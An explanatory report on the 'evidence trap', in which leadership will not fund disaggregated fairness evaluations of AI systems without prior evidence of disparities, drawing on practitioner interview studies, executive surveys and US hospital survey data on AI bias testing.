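# The evidence trap in funding fairness evaluations of AI systems

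## What disaggregated evaluations are and how the funding problem arises

A disaggregated evaluation is a test that reports an AI system's performance separately for different groups of people, not only on average. Companies and researchers use these tests to look for performance disparities, which are differences between groups in how well a system works. For example, a speech recogniser might mishear speakers of one dialect more often than speakers of another. The tests take money and staff time, and a company's leadership (the managers and executives who control both) may want a reason to spend them. If the only reason they accept is evidence that the system already works worse for some group, the team is caught in the evidence trap, because it needs to run the test to get that evidence.

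An invented example shows why an average is not enough. A company tests a system on 10,000 cases. Of these, 9,500 come from people in group A, and the system gets 4% of them wrong, which makes 380 errors. The other 500 come from group B, and there it gets 20% wrong, or 100 errors. The overall error rate is a weighted average:

(0.95 × 4%) + (0.05 × 20%) = 3.8% + 1.0% = 4.8%

The overall error rate of 4.8% doesn't show that group B's error rate is five times group A's. Group B makes up a twentieth of the total, so even complete failure there would raise the overall rate only to 8.8%. The average also gives engineers little reason to look for the gap, because halving group B's error rate would improve the overall figure by half a percentage point, about as much as cutting group A's from 4% to 3.5%. Public rankings of language models have the same weakness, according to *Who Defines "Best"?*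 (2026), since a single overall score can hide differences between subjects, groups and users' purposes.

Real gaps can be wider than the invented one. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) tested the face-recognition software that UK police use to search custody photographs. According to Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, the false positive identification rate, the share of searches that turn up a wrong person, was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for black subjects. The size of that gap depends on how close a match the operator requires.

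### What an evaluation needs

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a disaggregated evaluation as a series of choices, many of which affect the results. Before starting, a team needs a goal, a metric, a set of groups, a labelled dataset and people to do the work.

A team's goal may be to find out whether a disparity exists or, if it already knows of one, to find the cause. It may want to study what happened to particular people who used the system or what is likely to happen to future users, which is usually harder.

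The choice of metric matters because "error" covers different kinds of mistakes. When a face scanner controls an office door, a false positive lets a stranger in at the employer's expense, while a false negative locks an employee out of work. A test that reports only one of these rates will miss a disparity in the other. The same disparity can also be described in different ways. If the scanner wrongly rejects 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people, a summary could report the gap as nine percentage points or as a factor of ten. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) examines the problem by applying several fairness measures to the same face recognition task.

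The evaluator then has to choose which groups to compare. The best-known disaggregated evaluation, the 2018 Gender Shades study, found that three commercial programs for guessing gender from a photograph made more errors on women with darker skin than on women overall or on darker-skinned people overall. Splitting the results by sex alone, or by skin tone alone, would have understated the problem. The groups a system fails may also differ from those a company has on record. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) examined a model that looks for enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Its accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded attributes such as sex, age, race and the angle of the X-ray, and from 0.61 to 0.92 across 15 groups found by a clustering algorithm. Some of the wider spread may come from differences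 in how common the condition was in each cluster, and the worst cluster consisted mostly of images that the model had classified as positive, which is not a recognisable group of people.

The dataset is often where the money goes. It needs enough cases from each group, a correct answer for each case, and a label saying which group the person belongs to. The company in the invented example already has its 10,000 results; it may lack only the column that says A or B. Barocas and colleagues compare four ways of getting a dataset:

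- Reusing an existing one is quick and cheap, but it may hold few people from the group in question. The Gender Shades researchers found that women with darker skin made up 7.4% of one standard collection of face images and 4.4% of another, so they built their own.
- Scraping data from the web gives more control over who is in it, and raises questions about consent.
- Records from the system's own use reflect its real users, but often lack group labels.
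- Collecting new data from people who state their own group is the most flexible method and by far the most expensive, perhaps feasible only for teams with extensive resources.

Labels for race are especially scarce. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that few of the practitioners interviewed outside employment, healthcare and some financial services had direct access to such data. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn has self-reported race or ethnicity for only about 6% of its US members. The company instead estimates the probability of each race or ethnicity from members' surnames and locations, then compares groups under encryption so that no team sees a member's identity, estimated race and results together. The system is split between two parties,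 and testing its software cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable system without the split.

A system's developers know its parts and intended uses, and can test it before release. Outside evaluators can usually observe only the system's outputs for the inputs they give it, but they sometimes notice what developers overlook, and readers may find their results more credible.

### Confirmatory and exploratory evaluations

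Barocas and colleagues draw another distinction that affects what leadership can reasonably ask for. In a confirmatory evaluation, the designers state a hypothesis in advance and seek a conclusive answer. They have to account for everything else that affects performance, because a gap that looks like an effect of race may come from something correlated with race in that dataset. For instance, a US government test of face recognition found more missed matches for Asian people than for Black or white people. According to its report, the groups also differed in how much time had passed between each person's two photographs, which might explain the result.

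In an exploratory evaluation, the team looks for gaps worth following up, often with data it can get easily. The results may not be conclusive, but the team can use them to design a confirmatory test later. Barocas and colleagues think most of the well-known disaggregated evaluations are exploratory, because confirmatory ones are so difficult to design. A manager who wants conclusive proof of a disparity before paying for any test is therefore asking for the results of the most demanding kind of evaluation when a team would normally be seeking funds for a modest one.

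### The trap, step by step

The loop runs as follows.

1. Someone on a product team suspects that the system works worse for some group of its users.
2. The team asks leadership for money, data and staff time to test this.
3. Leadership asks for evidence that the system harms that group. The team has none that leadership will accept, and leadership declines or postpones the request.
4. Nobody runs the evaluation, so nobody measures a disparity.
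5. The next request meets the same question, and the team has no better answer than before.

Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) heard about this loop from product teams and called it a "vicious cycle" in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*.

This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. In the invented example, the manager has a real number, 4.8%, and the team has a hunch. People can start to mistake the absence of a recorded disparity for the absence of a disparity. If a company never sorts its results by group, the probability that its test records show no disparity is 1 whether or not the system fails group B. The lack of a recorded disparity therefore should not change anyone's estimate of whether the system fails that group.

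### What counts as evidence

Whether the funding problem arises depends on what leadership means by "evidence" in step 3. It could mean a disparity measured in this system, disparities measured in similar systems, a reasoned suspicion, or a user's complaint. Only the first requires the team to have already done the test.

Results from similar systems are often available. Barocas and colleagues cite a study of five commercial speech recognisers, all of which had much higher error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers. A team building another speech recogniser therefore has decent grounds for concern. A team building a chatbot could cite *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), which tested three leading language models of the time. It found that undesirable behaviour, including less accurate and less truthful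 answers, disproportionately affected users with weaker English, less education or origins outside the US. A sceptical manager can reply that those were other companies' models and that newer ones have replaced them. The reply has some force, since systems do differ. At LinkedIn, Osoba and colleagues measured two of the company's ranking systems and found low bias in both, although their method can understate a gap when surnames and locations are weak predictors of people's race.

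A team may also have grounds for its suspicion, such as knowing that its training data contain very few examples from group B. One practitioner whom Andrus and colleagues interviewed used no data and instead worked with subject experts on a causal diagram of how discrimination could enter a client's system. Complaints are more concrete, but they arrive after release and only from people who bother to complain. Holstein and colleagues (2019), in *Improving fairness in machine learning systems*, found that teams often learned of serious problems through complaints; one engineer said you find out when "someone raises hell online". In their survey, 80% of the respondents whose teams had found no fairness problems suspected that some had gone undetected, though that figure doesn't show how many of them were right.

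The trap arises only if leadership accepts no evidence except a disparity measured in the system itself. A manager who would consider competitors' failures or repeated complaints may still refuse to fund an evaluation, perhaps because the money is needed elsewhere, but that refusal is not circular and better arguments could change it. Some companies also test without waiting for evidence of harm. LinkedIn, for example, says it measures because its published principles commit it to treating members fairly.

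### What a measured disparity shows

Suppose the team gets its funding and finds the 4% and 20% error rates. It then knows that the system made more errors on group B in this test, but not whether the system is unfair. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows why the error rates alone are not enough to determine that.

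Their argument concerns an ideal predictor. If X is the information available about a person and Y is the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, the ideal predictor returns E[Y | X], the exact probability of the outcome given that information. Even this predictor is not guaranteed to perform equally across groups in any of the causal settings they study. The invented example can arise in this way. Suppose the information places everyone in group A at either a 4% or a 96% chance of the outcome, and everyone in group B at either 20% or 80%. A model that uses these exact probabilities and always predicts the likelier result will be wrong 4% of the time for A and 20% of the time for B. No model with the same information could do better. The problem might still be fixable if the company chose information that is less predictive for group B, but retraining the model on the same information would not fix it.

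A model can perform equally well for different groups and still be unfair. A medical model might learn from records in which doctors missed many illnesses in group B. It could match the records equally well for both groups and miss the same patients the doctors missed. Barocas and colleagues similarly argue that if the labels are wrong and nobody can tell how, a disaggregated evaluation is meaningless however carefully a team designs it. A company can also equalize performance by giving one group a worse model than it could have had.

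Biased samples cause a related problem. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data included 50% of people with the outcome in one group but only 25% in the other, while they included 80% of people without the outcome in both groups. With this kind of selection, even a model that is ideal for the recorded data may produce scores that mean different things for the two groups in the full population. An evaluator can't detect this from the recorded data without knowing something about how people came to be included.

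Their remedy is to state causal assumptions openly and add controlled comparisons. To check whether age explains group B's result, for example, an evaluator reweights the whole test population until its mix of ages matches group B's, calculates average performance in that reweighted population (M), and subtracts it from group B's actual performance:

T = performance in group B − M

A value of T near zero suggests that the difference in ages accounts for the gap. Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on California census records. Recorded characteristics such as age and education explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups when models predicted who earned over $50,000 than when they predicted who had public health insurance. However, a badly fitted model can pass this check as easily as a good one.

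A measured disparity also doesn't oblige anyone to act. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their face-recognition software was biased. The chiefs required closer matches, which reduced the bias, but reversed the change a month later because forces complained of fewer leads.

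## What practitioners report in interviews and workshops

The police chiefs had figures showing a bias and still went back to the biased setting. Accounts of the evidence trap, by contrast, usually come from engineers, designers and product managers who suspect a bias in their own system but have no figures. Researchers have collected such accounts since about 2019, mostly through interviews. These accounts are the most direct evidence of how the trap works, because companies seldom publish how they decide on internal budget requests. However, almost all of them come from the people who ask for money rather than the people who decide whether to grant it.

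### Early accounts of reactive work

Holstein and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 practitioners and conducted a survey, and found that teams often learned of problems through complaints. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of responsible AI (RAI), the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and related concerns. In some of the early studies, developers described finding biases by chance, or starting informal checks after a chat at the water cooler. Metcalf and colleagues (2019) heard of companies that told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases.

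For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people whose jobs included responsible AI projects. They most often struggled with a lack of accountability, poorly informed performance trade-offs, and incentives that worked against them, in companies whose decision-making only reacted to external pressure. Some companies had begun to evaluate their systems proactively, but this was not yet widespread.

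A company that reacts only to outside pressure accepts some evidence besides its own test results, but a team that wants to test before release has none of that evidence to show.

### What ten teams told Madaio and colleagues

Madaio and colleagues recruited 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies and asked each team to design a disaggregated evaluation of its own product. The products included text prediction, chatbots, fraud detection, software that summarises meetings, and a tool that identifies skills in résumés.

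A researcher first interviewed a manager from each team for 30 to 60 minutes. The team then met for two 90-minute workshops, two to six weeks apart, and worked through the choices that Barocas and colleagues set out. Seven of the ten teams completed both workshops. The researchers encouraged teams to continue the design on their own time between sessions. Some teams had other fairness work under way, but none had discussed the workshop topics again.

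Many of the difficulties were practical. Most teams had no standard performance metric for their kind of product. The text-prediction team usually measured how often users accepted a suggestion, which was little help in judging whether the suggestions harmed anyone. The fraud-detection team had to choose between investigators who wanted a strict model and a business side that didn't want to flag too many clients. Its technical manager said the customer decides which metric is best. The customers were money-transfer companies, and nobody had consulted the people whose payments the model might wrongly block.

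Money was a recurring topic. One participant said their team had no budget for extra testing that required new data or labels. Another, whose team declined to join the workshops, said "the main thing just comes down to funding". Participants repeatedly said that their companies provided resources only when fairness work fitted a business goal.

It was in this part of the discussion that several teams described the evidence trap and their frustration with it.

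A member of the résumé team, who gave the fullest account, liked to argue for funding with both a stick and a carrot. The stick was a list of things that could go wrong without testing. The team had a reasonable grasp of the harms its system might cause, but worried that this would not be enough to secure the money. The carrot would have been a success story about another team that had measured a difference between groups, then collected a little more data and adjusted its training to address it. The team had no such story, and the participant described having one as the "dream state".

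This account lacks two kinds of proof. Only a test of the résumé tool can show that it works worse for some group, but any team with a good result could show that such testing is worth paying for. If a success story would persuade leadership, the résumé team doesn't need its own results to get funding. It is waiting for another team to go first, and that team may be waiting too. The solution would then be to publish or circulate results, which costs far less than funding every team without question.

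### Which groups the teams would test first

Each team named many more groups than one evaluation could cover, so the researchers asked how the team would choose among them. Participants argued about this more than about any other part of the workshops and reached little agreement.

Several participants wanted to start with the most severe harms but had no way to measure severity. They would have to estimate it, often without having spoken to anyone in the groups concerned. A member of the chatbot team said the scale of the impact was "very difficult to know without measuring it first". Even a team that already has permission to test therefore faces a smaller version of the evidence trap, because it needs results to decide which results to collect. Some participants proposed multiplying the harm by the number of people affected. Madaio and colleagues point out that this tends to prioritize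 large groups over small ones that may be worse served.

Teams also fell back on considerations that were easier to judge:

- **Ease.** The résumé team thought of starting with people who dictate their résumés, because it was already working with an accessibility group. A member of the text-prediction team mentioned British English, where the team could fix problems quickly. Three of the seven teams discussed choosing groups partly by how easily they could fix a disparity.
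- **Publicity.** Participants imagined newspaper headlines or asked what might go viral. The text-prediction team considered how much bad press would follow if its product served a group badly. A chatbot developer hoped to catch offensive replies before users posted them.
- **Customers.** One participant said that if a company talks only about business performance, a project will put the groups that matter most to the business first. Almost every team described releasing products by market tier, usually starting with English in North America.

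These choices can affect later funding as well as fairness. A text predictor is unlikely to serve British English speakers worst. If a team tests them first and finds a small gap, a manager may conclude that there was little to find and refuse the next request. Madaio and colleagues did not follow the teams long enough to see whether this happens. Concern about publicity sometimes leads to a better choice. One participant rated speakers of African American English high on both severity and the risk of bad press. A team worried about headlines might therefore test a group that needed it, but would leave groups that attract less press coverage until later.

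### A second loop over demographic data

A team that gets its budget may still struggle to get demographic data. Andrus and colleagues, who interviewed 38 practitioners for their 2021 study, described a similar loop here. A team must justify collecting records of race or disability before it can start. The most convincing justification would be a known disparity, but the team needs the records to find one.

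The teams in Madaio and colleagues' workshops ran into this problem. The member of the résumé team quoted above doubted that the company had any approved way to collect the data. Because of existing agreements with customers, the team would also have to make substantial changes to its engineering or its data-sharing policies. Several teams considered asking their own colleagues to volunteer demographic details and samples of their writing or speech. A member of the text-prediction team noted that this data would come from "people who type like us". A product could pass such a test and still work poorly for the users the team was worried about, so the result could be falsely reassuring.

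This second loop is harder to argue with than the first, in which leadership withholds money to protect the budget. Privacy staff who refuse to let a team record people's race or disability may be protecting the same people the team wants to help. More evidence of harm would strengthen the team's case, but someone could still leak or misuse the records.

The law, or what people believe about it, adds to the difficulty. In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024), five of 16 interviewees described cases in which regulation, real or imagined, held back responsible AI work. Rules against collecting or using sensitive attributes are a well-known obstacle. One interviewee had got around such a rule by recording people's pronouns instead of their gender.

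### Numbers, stories and lawsuits

After 2022, researchers paid more attention to how practitioners persuade leadership. Ali and colleagues (2023) studied people trying to introduce ethics work at technology companies. Wang and colleagues summarise three barriers from that study: product launches override other concerns, ethics is difficult to quantify, and frequent reorganisations scatter what teams have learned. The difficulty of quantifying ethics helps explain why leadership might insist on a measured disparity. Launches have dates and sales forecasts, but people often raise fairness concerns without any figures. The barrier of frequent reorganisations suggests that teams can also lose evidence. If the people who measured a disparity move to other teams, their successors may have to make the case again.

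Between July and September 2023, Wang and colleagues interviewed 16 people at 13 companies in finance, healthcare, entertainment and other industries about what had led their employers to give responsible AI more priority. All of the interviewees had either influenced decisions about responsible AI or seen how their company made them, and four were managers or executives.

Three interviewees had found it effective to combine numbers with a story about a user's experience. Stories were usually easier to get, since they could come from complaints or from news reports about other companies. Seven interviewees wanted better ways to produce the numbers. The evidence trap is most severe for numbers, because a team can collect stories without leadership's help but usually needs money, data and staff to measure a disparity.

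Yet the interviews also describe leaders who seem to have supported fairness work without demanding a disparity measured in their own company's system. Every interviewee named publicity, particularly fear of bad press, as a major motive. Six said it helped to have a list of other companies' public failures, and one of them called "pointing to failures of other companies" the most effective approach. Another interviewee said fairness and privacy were already so familiar at their company that bias testing got plenty of support, unlike work on transparency or on how AI affects workers.

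One interviewee said that press coverage makes lawsuits more likely, and that even a weak case could expose embarrassing material if it reached discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents. Wang and colleagues report this as a reason companies invest in RAI, since they want to avoid publicity that could lead to a lawsuit. The same fear could also discourage a company from testing, because an opposing lawyer would ask for a report that shows a disparity. The interviewee came close to this point elsewhere, mentioning that companies are unsure whether the work itself might create risk. Stronger evidence of harm would not persuade a leader with that worry, and might give them another reason to avoid putting the subject in writing.

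Leadership can also approve a smaller evaluation than the team asked for. Smith, Burke and Fiesler interviewed 21 fairness experts from universities and industry for *Pragmatic Fairness* (2025) and identified three constraints on evaluations in companies: competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need to get buy-in. Under these constraints, practitioners settle for an evaluation that is satisfactory instead of ideal. For example, a team given two weeks and an old dataset might run a shallow test that the company then records as a fairness check.

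### Whether testing has become more common

More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies give responsible AI (RAI) work less priority than other AI development. RAI teams are often understaffed and have to work within deadlines and budgets that product teams set. Leaders frequently resist requests for RAI work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups have an even harder time than large companies, because they have to release products quickly to survive.

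However, many practitioners in studies published since 2023 say fairness testing is more established. Voria and colleagues found that some developers had come to test for fairness routinely, especially where their company helped them learn the tools. Other researchers describe teams that look for bias in their training data while still deciding what problem the system should solve. Companies have also created specialist jobs in responsible AI, which early studies rarely mention.

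Both findings can be true, since a company can run regular fairness tests and still spend far more on everything else. The figure of 120 counts papers, not companies, and covers the whole period since 2019, so it can't show whether the neglect has become less common. The signs of progress are also limited because some of the newer studies rely on fairness specialists, whose employers have already decided to pay for some fairness work. Teams at companies that never hired a specialist are less likely to appear in these studies.

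*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, late 2025) reports much less encouraging results from interviews with 26 people who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries. Twelve reported limited or no fairness evaluation. Eleven relied on ordinary performance measures such as overall accuracy, and only three used measures designed to compare groups or similar individuals. One participant thought that a Covid-19 model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%, a standard that the system in the invented example would easily meet.

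Sixteen of the 26 practitioners said that fairness played no part in decisions when it competed with performance or deadlines, and one called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake".

The sample included a professor and seven people whose job title was AI or machine-learning researcher. Some participants worked in fields such as wireless communication and remote sensing, where there may be no groups of people to compare. One participant's example of a fairness requirement was that a model should predict traffic levels consistently across all types of road. The interviews therefore don't show that nearly half of all AI teams skip a test they need. Still, the participants are a useful contrast to the specialists in other studies. Most worked in teams of four to 12 people, and some had barely come across the idea of fairness in AI before the interview.

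The evidence trap does not seem to explain why these participants did so little testing. When Boufaied and colleagues asked about the challenges of identifying and applying fairness, 12 participants described problems with data, and fewer mentioned unclear definitions, the behaviour of the models or a lack of time. None of the categories covers requests refused for lack of evidence. One participant said that fairness had never involved a trade-off on his project because it had not been required. On teams like his, the loop never starts, because nobody has raised a suspicion for leadership to reject.

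The numbers may be harder to produce for newer systems. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners working with generative AI struggle to define a fair output because the range of possible outputs is so large and it is often unclear which groups they affect. A team can compare a speech recogniser's error rate across groups, but a chatbot that gives advice may have no single equivalent measure. A manager who wants one figure before funding a test is therefore harder to satisfy when the product is a chatbot.

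### Who took part and who did not

This testimony may not represent the industry, because Madaio and colleagues recruited participants through direct emails, message boards about AI fairness and referrals from earlier participants. Volunteers probably care about fairness more than most of their colleagues do, so they may have made more requests and met more refusals. They may also work at unusually tolerant companies, since an employee who expected to be punished for raising the subject might not volunteer. The first bias would overstate the industry's resistance and the second would understate it, and nobody knows which is larger.

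The three companies are anonymous, and six of the seven teams that finished the workshops worked on language products. Teams that build medical software or screen loan applications deal with different regulators and records, so their experience may differ. The researchers say their findings may not apply to all teams and companies.

Their evidence for the loop is also weaker than its later fame suggests. They report that "several teams" described it but give no number, and all the quotations illustrating it come from one member of the résumé team. That person was talking about a conversation that had not yet happened. At the end of the second workshop, the team was still discussing whether to arrange a meeting with its vice-president. None of the quotations describes a particular request that leadership turned down for lack of evidence.

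So the evidence that leadership asks for proof and then says no is largely what teams expected to happen. They may well have been right, since they knew their managers and the researchers did not. Expecting a refusal can also have the same effect as receiving one if it stops a team from asking. But the remedies differ, because a team that has only assumed there is a rule against funding tests without proof could find out by asking, while an actual rule would have to be changed.

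These studies are not fully independent. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach, both of Microsoft Research, co-wrote the 2019 interview study, the 2021 guide to designing evaluations, the 2022 workshop study and the 2026 review. Their experience inside the industry probably helped them recruit participants and understand what they heard, but agreement among these four publications is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated researchers would be. The study by Wang and colleagues is a useful check because a different group carried it out, although two of its three authors worked for a company that sells RAI products.

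The most serious gap is the lack of testimony from leaders about why they refuse requests. The only accounts on record come from the people who wanted the money. The 33 participants in the workshop study included product managers and technical managers but no executives. Wang and colleagues interviewed four managers or executives, but asked what had raised the priority of RAI, not why anyone had turned down a request. A vice-president who refused might say that the team had asked for too much, that the proposed test was badly designed, or that other teams had made stronger cases. Some of these explanations would be true, even if others were self-serving.

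### Lack of evidence as a reason and as an excuse

A manager may ask for evidence because it would change the decision, or because asking is easier than saying no. The team can't tell which until it comes back with the evidence.

McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. Six reported a lack of systematic bias testing. Where testing happened, it was usually informal and began because an individual was interested. Some interviewees had identified a bias but felt unable to act on it, because leadership had dismissed their concerns before or because they expected resistance. A senior data analyst said that even when someone spotted a bias, it often did not become a priority. In sectors such as finance and insurance, the analyst explained, staff present senior leaders with options for what information a model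 should use, and the leaders choose mainly according to their profit targets. More measurement would have made little difference to those decisions, because the leaders could already see the trade-off.

At some companies in Wang and colleagues' study, other firms' failures persuaded leaders to give their support. This is also a problem for the trap, because the team could gather that evidence from a newspaper. The strict form of the trap occurs only if leaders would reject such evidence but would pay for testing once shown a disparity in their own company's system. Such leaders may be common, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Madaio and colleagues quote anyone who describes dealing with one first-hand.

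Participants in both studies offer a simpler explanation, that fairness is a low priority. One workshop participant asked how a team could persuade someone who wants to increase market share to prioritise an evaluation that does nothing for that goal. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees doubted that any company would care much about fairness "until it starts hurting their wallets". When a leader who thinks this way says "show me evidence of harm", they may mean harm to the company. The 20% error rate in the invented example might not qualify, because group B accounts for only one case in twenty. The team would have escaped the trap by measuring the disparity, but would still have no money to address it.

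Practitioners' accounts establish the low priority of fairness work much better than they establish the trap. Practitioners at many companies describe this low priority, in studies by many different researchers, and it would lead to refusals whether or not a team had evidence. The trap probably operates in some places, most plausibly where a leader is undecided and competing requests come with numbers. To find out how often, researchers would need to follow requests from the first suspicion to the final decision and compare the outcomes of those with and without a measured disparity. They have rarely used methods that could do this. Of the 161 studies in the 2026 review, 106 used interviews, three observed and questioned people while they worked, and two ran controlled experiments.

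## How often fairness evaluations are done: surveys and counts of published results

Interviews can show how a request for testing fails, but not how many AI systems go untested. Some researchers have tried to find out by surveying people about what their organisations do, which works only if those people know and answer honestly. Others have counted published results, which misses any tests that companies did not publish. Both kinds of figures are most detailed for medicine and much less detailed for technology companies.

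### What practitioners and executives report

Holstein and colleagues surveyed 267 practitioners for *Improving fairness in machine learning systems*, recruiting them through contacts at more than 40 companies and through online groups for people who work in machine learning. When asked how much their team prioritised fairness, 21% answered "a lot" or "a great deal" and 36% "not at all".

Respondents saw only the questions that fitted their earlier answers. About 168 of them were asked whether their team had ever found a possible fairness problem in its products, and 49%, or roughly 82 people, said yes. Only about 56 people in the whole survey said their team gave fairness high priority. Even if all 56 were among the 82, the other 26 or so were on teams that had found a possible problem and still did not give fairness high priority.

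The survey provides less evidence about testing itself, because only 26% of respondents saw the questions about it. Of those, 23% (about 16 people) said it was very or extremely accurate that their team had fairness metrics, and 20% (about 14 people) said the same of automated fairness tests. The people who saw these questions may not be typical even of the survey's respondents, who were volunteers, like the interviewees.

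*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2025), by Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, reports a much larger survey of senior managers, executives and board members at 1,000 companies, each with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The survey was conducted in February and March 2024. The consulting firm Accenture funded the work, and four of the seven authors worked there.

The researchers scored each company from 0 to 100 on two scales. The organisational scale covered measures such as policies, committees and training. The operational scale measured the share of specific safeguards that a company had fully put into practice, counting only safeguards against risks it considered relevant. On the organisational scale, 72% of companies reached one of the top two of five levels, compared with 7% on the operational scale. The average operational score was about 35, meaning that the average company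 had fully adopted about a third of the relevant safeguards.

The executives' answers are also much more favourable than what staff told interviewers. More than three-quarters said their chief executive or board took full responsibility for responsible AI, and none said these leaders were not actively involved. Only 1.8% said their company had no way of identifying AI risks beyond performance measures such as accuracy. In the interviews by Boufaied and colleagues, 11 of 26 practitioners relied on such measures to judge fairness. The difference may arise partly because the two groups worked at different companies, but executives also have reasons to describe their own company favourably, which Reuel and colleagues list among the survey's limitations.

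The survey included a question about how far the company had adopted "assessment of performance across different demographic groups", on a five-step scale from "not applied" to "fully operationalized". The published paper has charts for seven other sets of safeguards but gives no result for this question. It also omits the answers to a question about what share of the AI budget went to responsible AI. The closest published figures are for data-quality checks. Among companies asked about six of these checks, between 43% and 50% had fully adopted each one, including a check that the data represent the population where the company will use the system.

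Even if the researchers had published the result on demographic groups, it would have covered only a minority of companies. They asked about fairness safeguards only if the respondent had picked discrimination and fairness as a relevant risk, and 29% did, compared with 51% for privacy and data governance. Some of the other 71% may have been right that the risk was irrelevant, since a system that schedules pipeline maintenance has no groups of users to compare. But a company might consider the risk irrelevant only because it had never tested for it, and the researchers would not have asked that company about testing. They also excluded companies that saw no AI risks and expected no AI regulation, and those companies are probably among the least likely to test.

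### Bias testing in American hospitals

Hospitals use predictive models to estimate which patients are likely to develop an infection, fall, return after discharge or miss an appointment. The American Hospital Association sends an information technology survey to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks that the person who knows most about the subject fill it in. Of nonfederal general hospitals, 58% responded in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Analysts weight the answers to adjust for the hospitals that did not respond.

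Both surveys asked what share of a hospital's predictive models had been evaluated on data from that hospital or its health system. Respondents answered separately for accuracy and for bias. The questionnaire's example for bias was equal false positive rates "across patients from different races, conditions, or other factors".

In *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed 2023 survey answers from hospitals. Among hospitals that used predictive AI models, 61% evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias* (2025) also reported the 44% figure.

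*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023, 44% of hospitals had tested all or most of their models for bias and another 29% had tested some or a few, or 73% in total. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 56% did no bias testing. In 2024 the figures were 57% and 17%, or 74% in total. Another 21% did not know, which leaves about 5% that said they had tested none of their models.

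The 21% who didn't know whether anyone had checked the models for bias may matter more than the 5%. Respondents were usually the hospital's chief information officer or someone similar, so if they didn't know, either nobody had checked or the results had not been shared widely. Fewer respondents, 15%, didn't know whether the models had been checked for accuracy.

The survey's answers could overstate or understate how much testing is done. A hospital that once compared a model's errors in patients with and without diabetes could truthfully say it had tested for bias, although it had learned nothing about race or sex. About 80% of hospitals that use predictive models get some from the company that supplies their electronic health records, and if that company tested a model on other hospitals' patients, the test would not count in the survey. The survey also did not cover what the tests found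 or whether anyone acted on the results.

### Whether testing follows money

Testing varies with a hospital's resources. Nong and colleagues found more testing at hospitals with higher profit margins, at members of multi-hospital systems and at hospitals that developed their own models, Fierce Healthcare reports. They think hospitals that develop their own models test more because building and testing a model take similar skills. The table uses Chang and colleagues' published figures to show the share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models.

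| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 41% | 52% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 75% | 47% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 45% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 37% | 50% |
| Urban | 75% | 47% | 61% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 35% | 43% |
| Non-profit | 72% | 38% | 55% |
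| For-profit | 83% | 85% | 83% |

Belonging to a health system makes a much bigger difference than size. In 2024 members were twice as likely as independent hospitals to test most of their models for bias, and nearly all of that year's growth came from members. A system can test a model once and share the result, which makes testing cheaper for each hospital. Because the survey question accepts data from the "health system", one test by a chain of 20 hospitals could also count as 20 hospitals that tested. The for-profit figures, which are almost identical for accuracy and bias, may reflect a few large chains giving the same answers for many hospitals.

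However, hospitals with more money do not always test their AI tools for bias. Before she worked on the survey, Nong interviewed people at 13 academic medical centres, which usually have far more expertise than a small rural hospital. Only four described considering equity in how they governed AI, she told Tradeoffs, and they did not consistently require bias evaluations. At some centres, a single person decided which tools to use.

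Hospitals that used models to predict risks for inpatients were also more likely to test them than hospitals that used models for billing or outpatient follow-up. Nong and colleagues suggest that hospitals may wrongly see administrative uses as less risky. Nong gives the example of a model that predicts who will miss an appointment. If a clinic double-books those patients, they may get only five minutes with a doctor and start to avoid care. Staff who think of the model as a scheduling tool may never suspect a problem, and so don't ask for a test.

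### How much of the gap is specific to fairness

The evidence trap concerns proof of unfairness, so it cannot explain why a hospital doesn't check whether a model is accurate. Comparing how often hospitals test for accuracy with how often they test for bias gives a rough idea of how much of the neglect is specific to fairness.

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed a slightly different sample from the 2024 survey, consisting of 1,752 hospitals that used predictive models. They counted a hospital as carrying out a check if it did so for most or all of its models:

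- 65.6% checked accuracy.
- 52.9% checked for bias.
- 46.7% did both and also monitored the models after introducing them.
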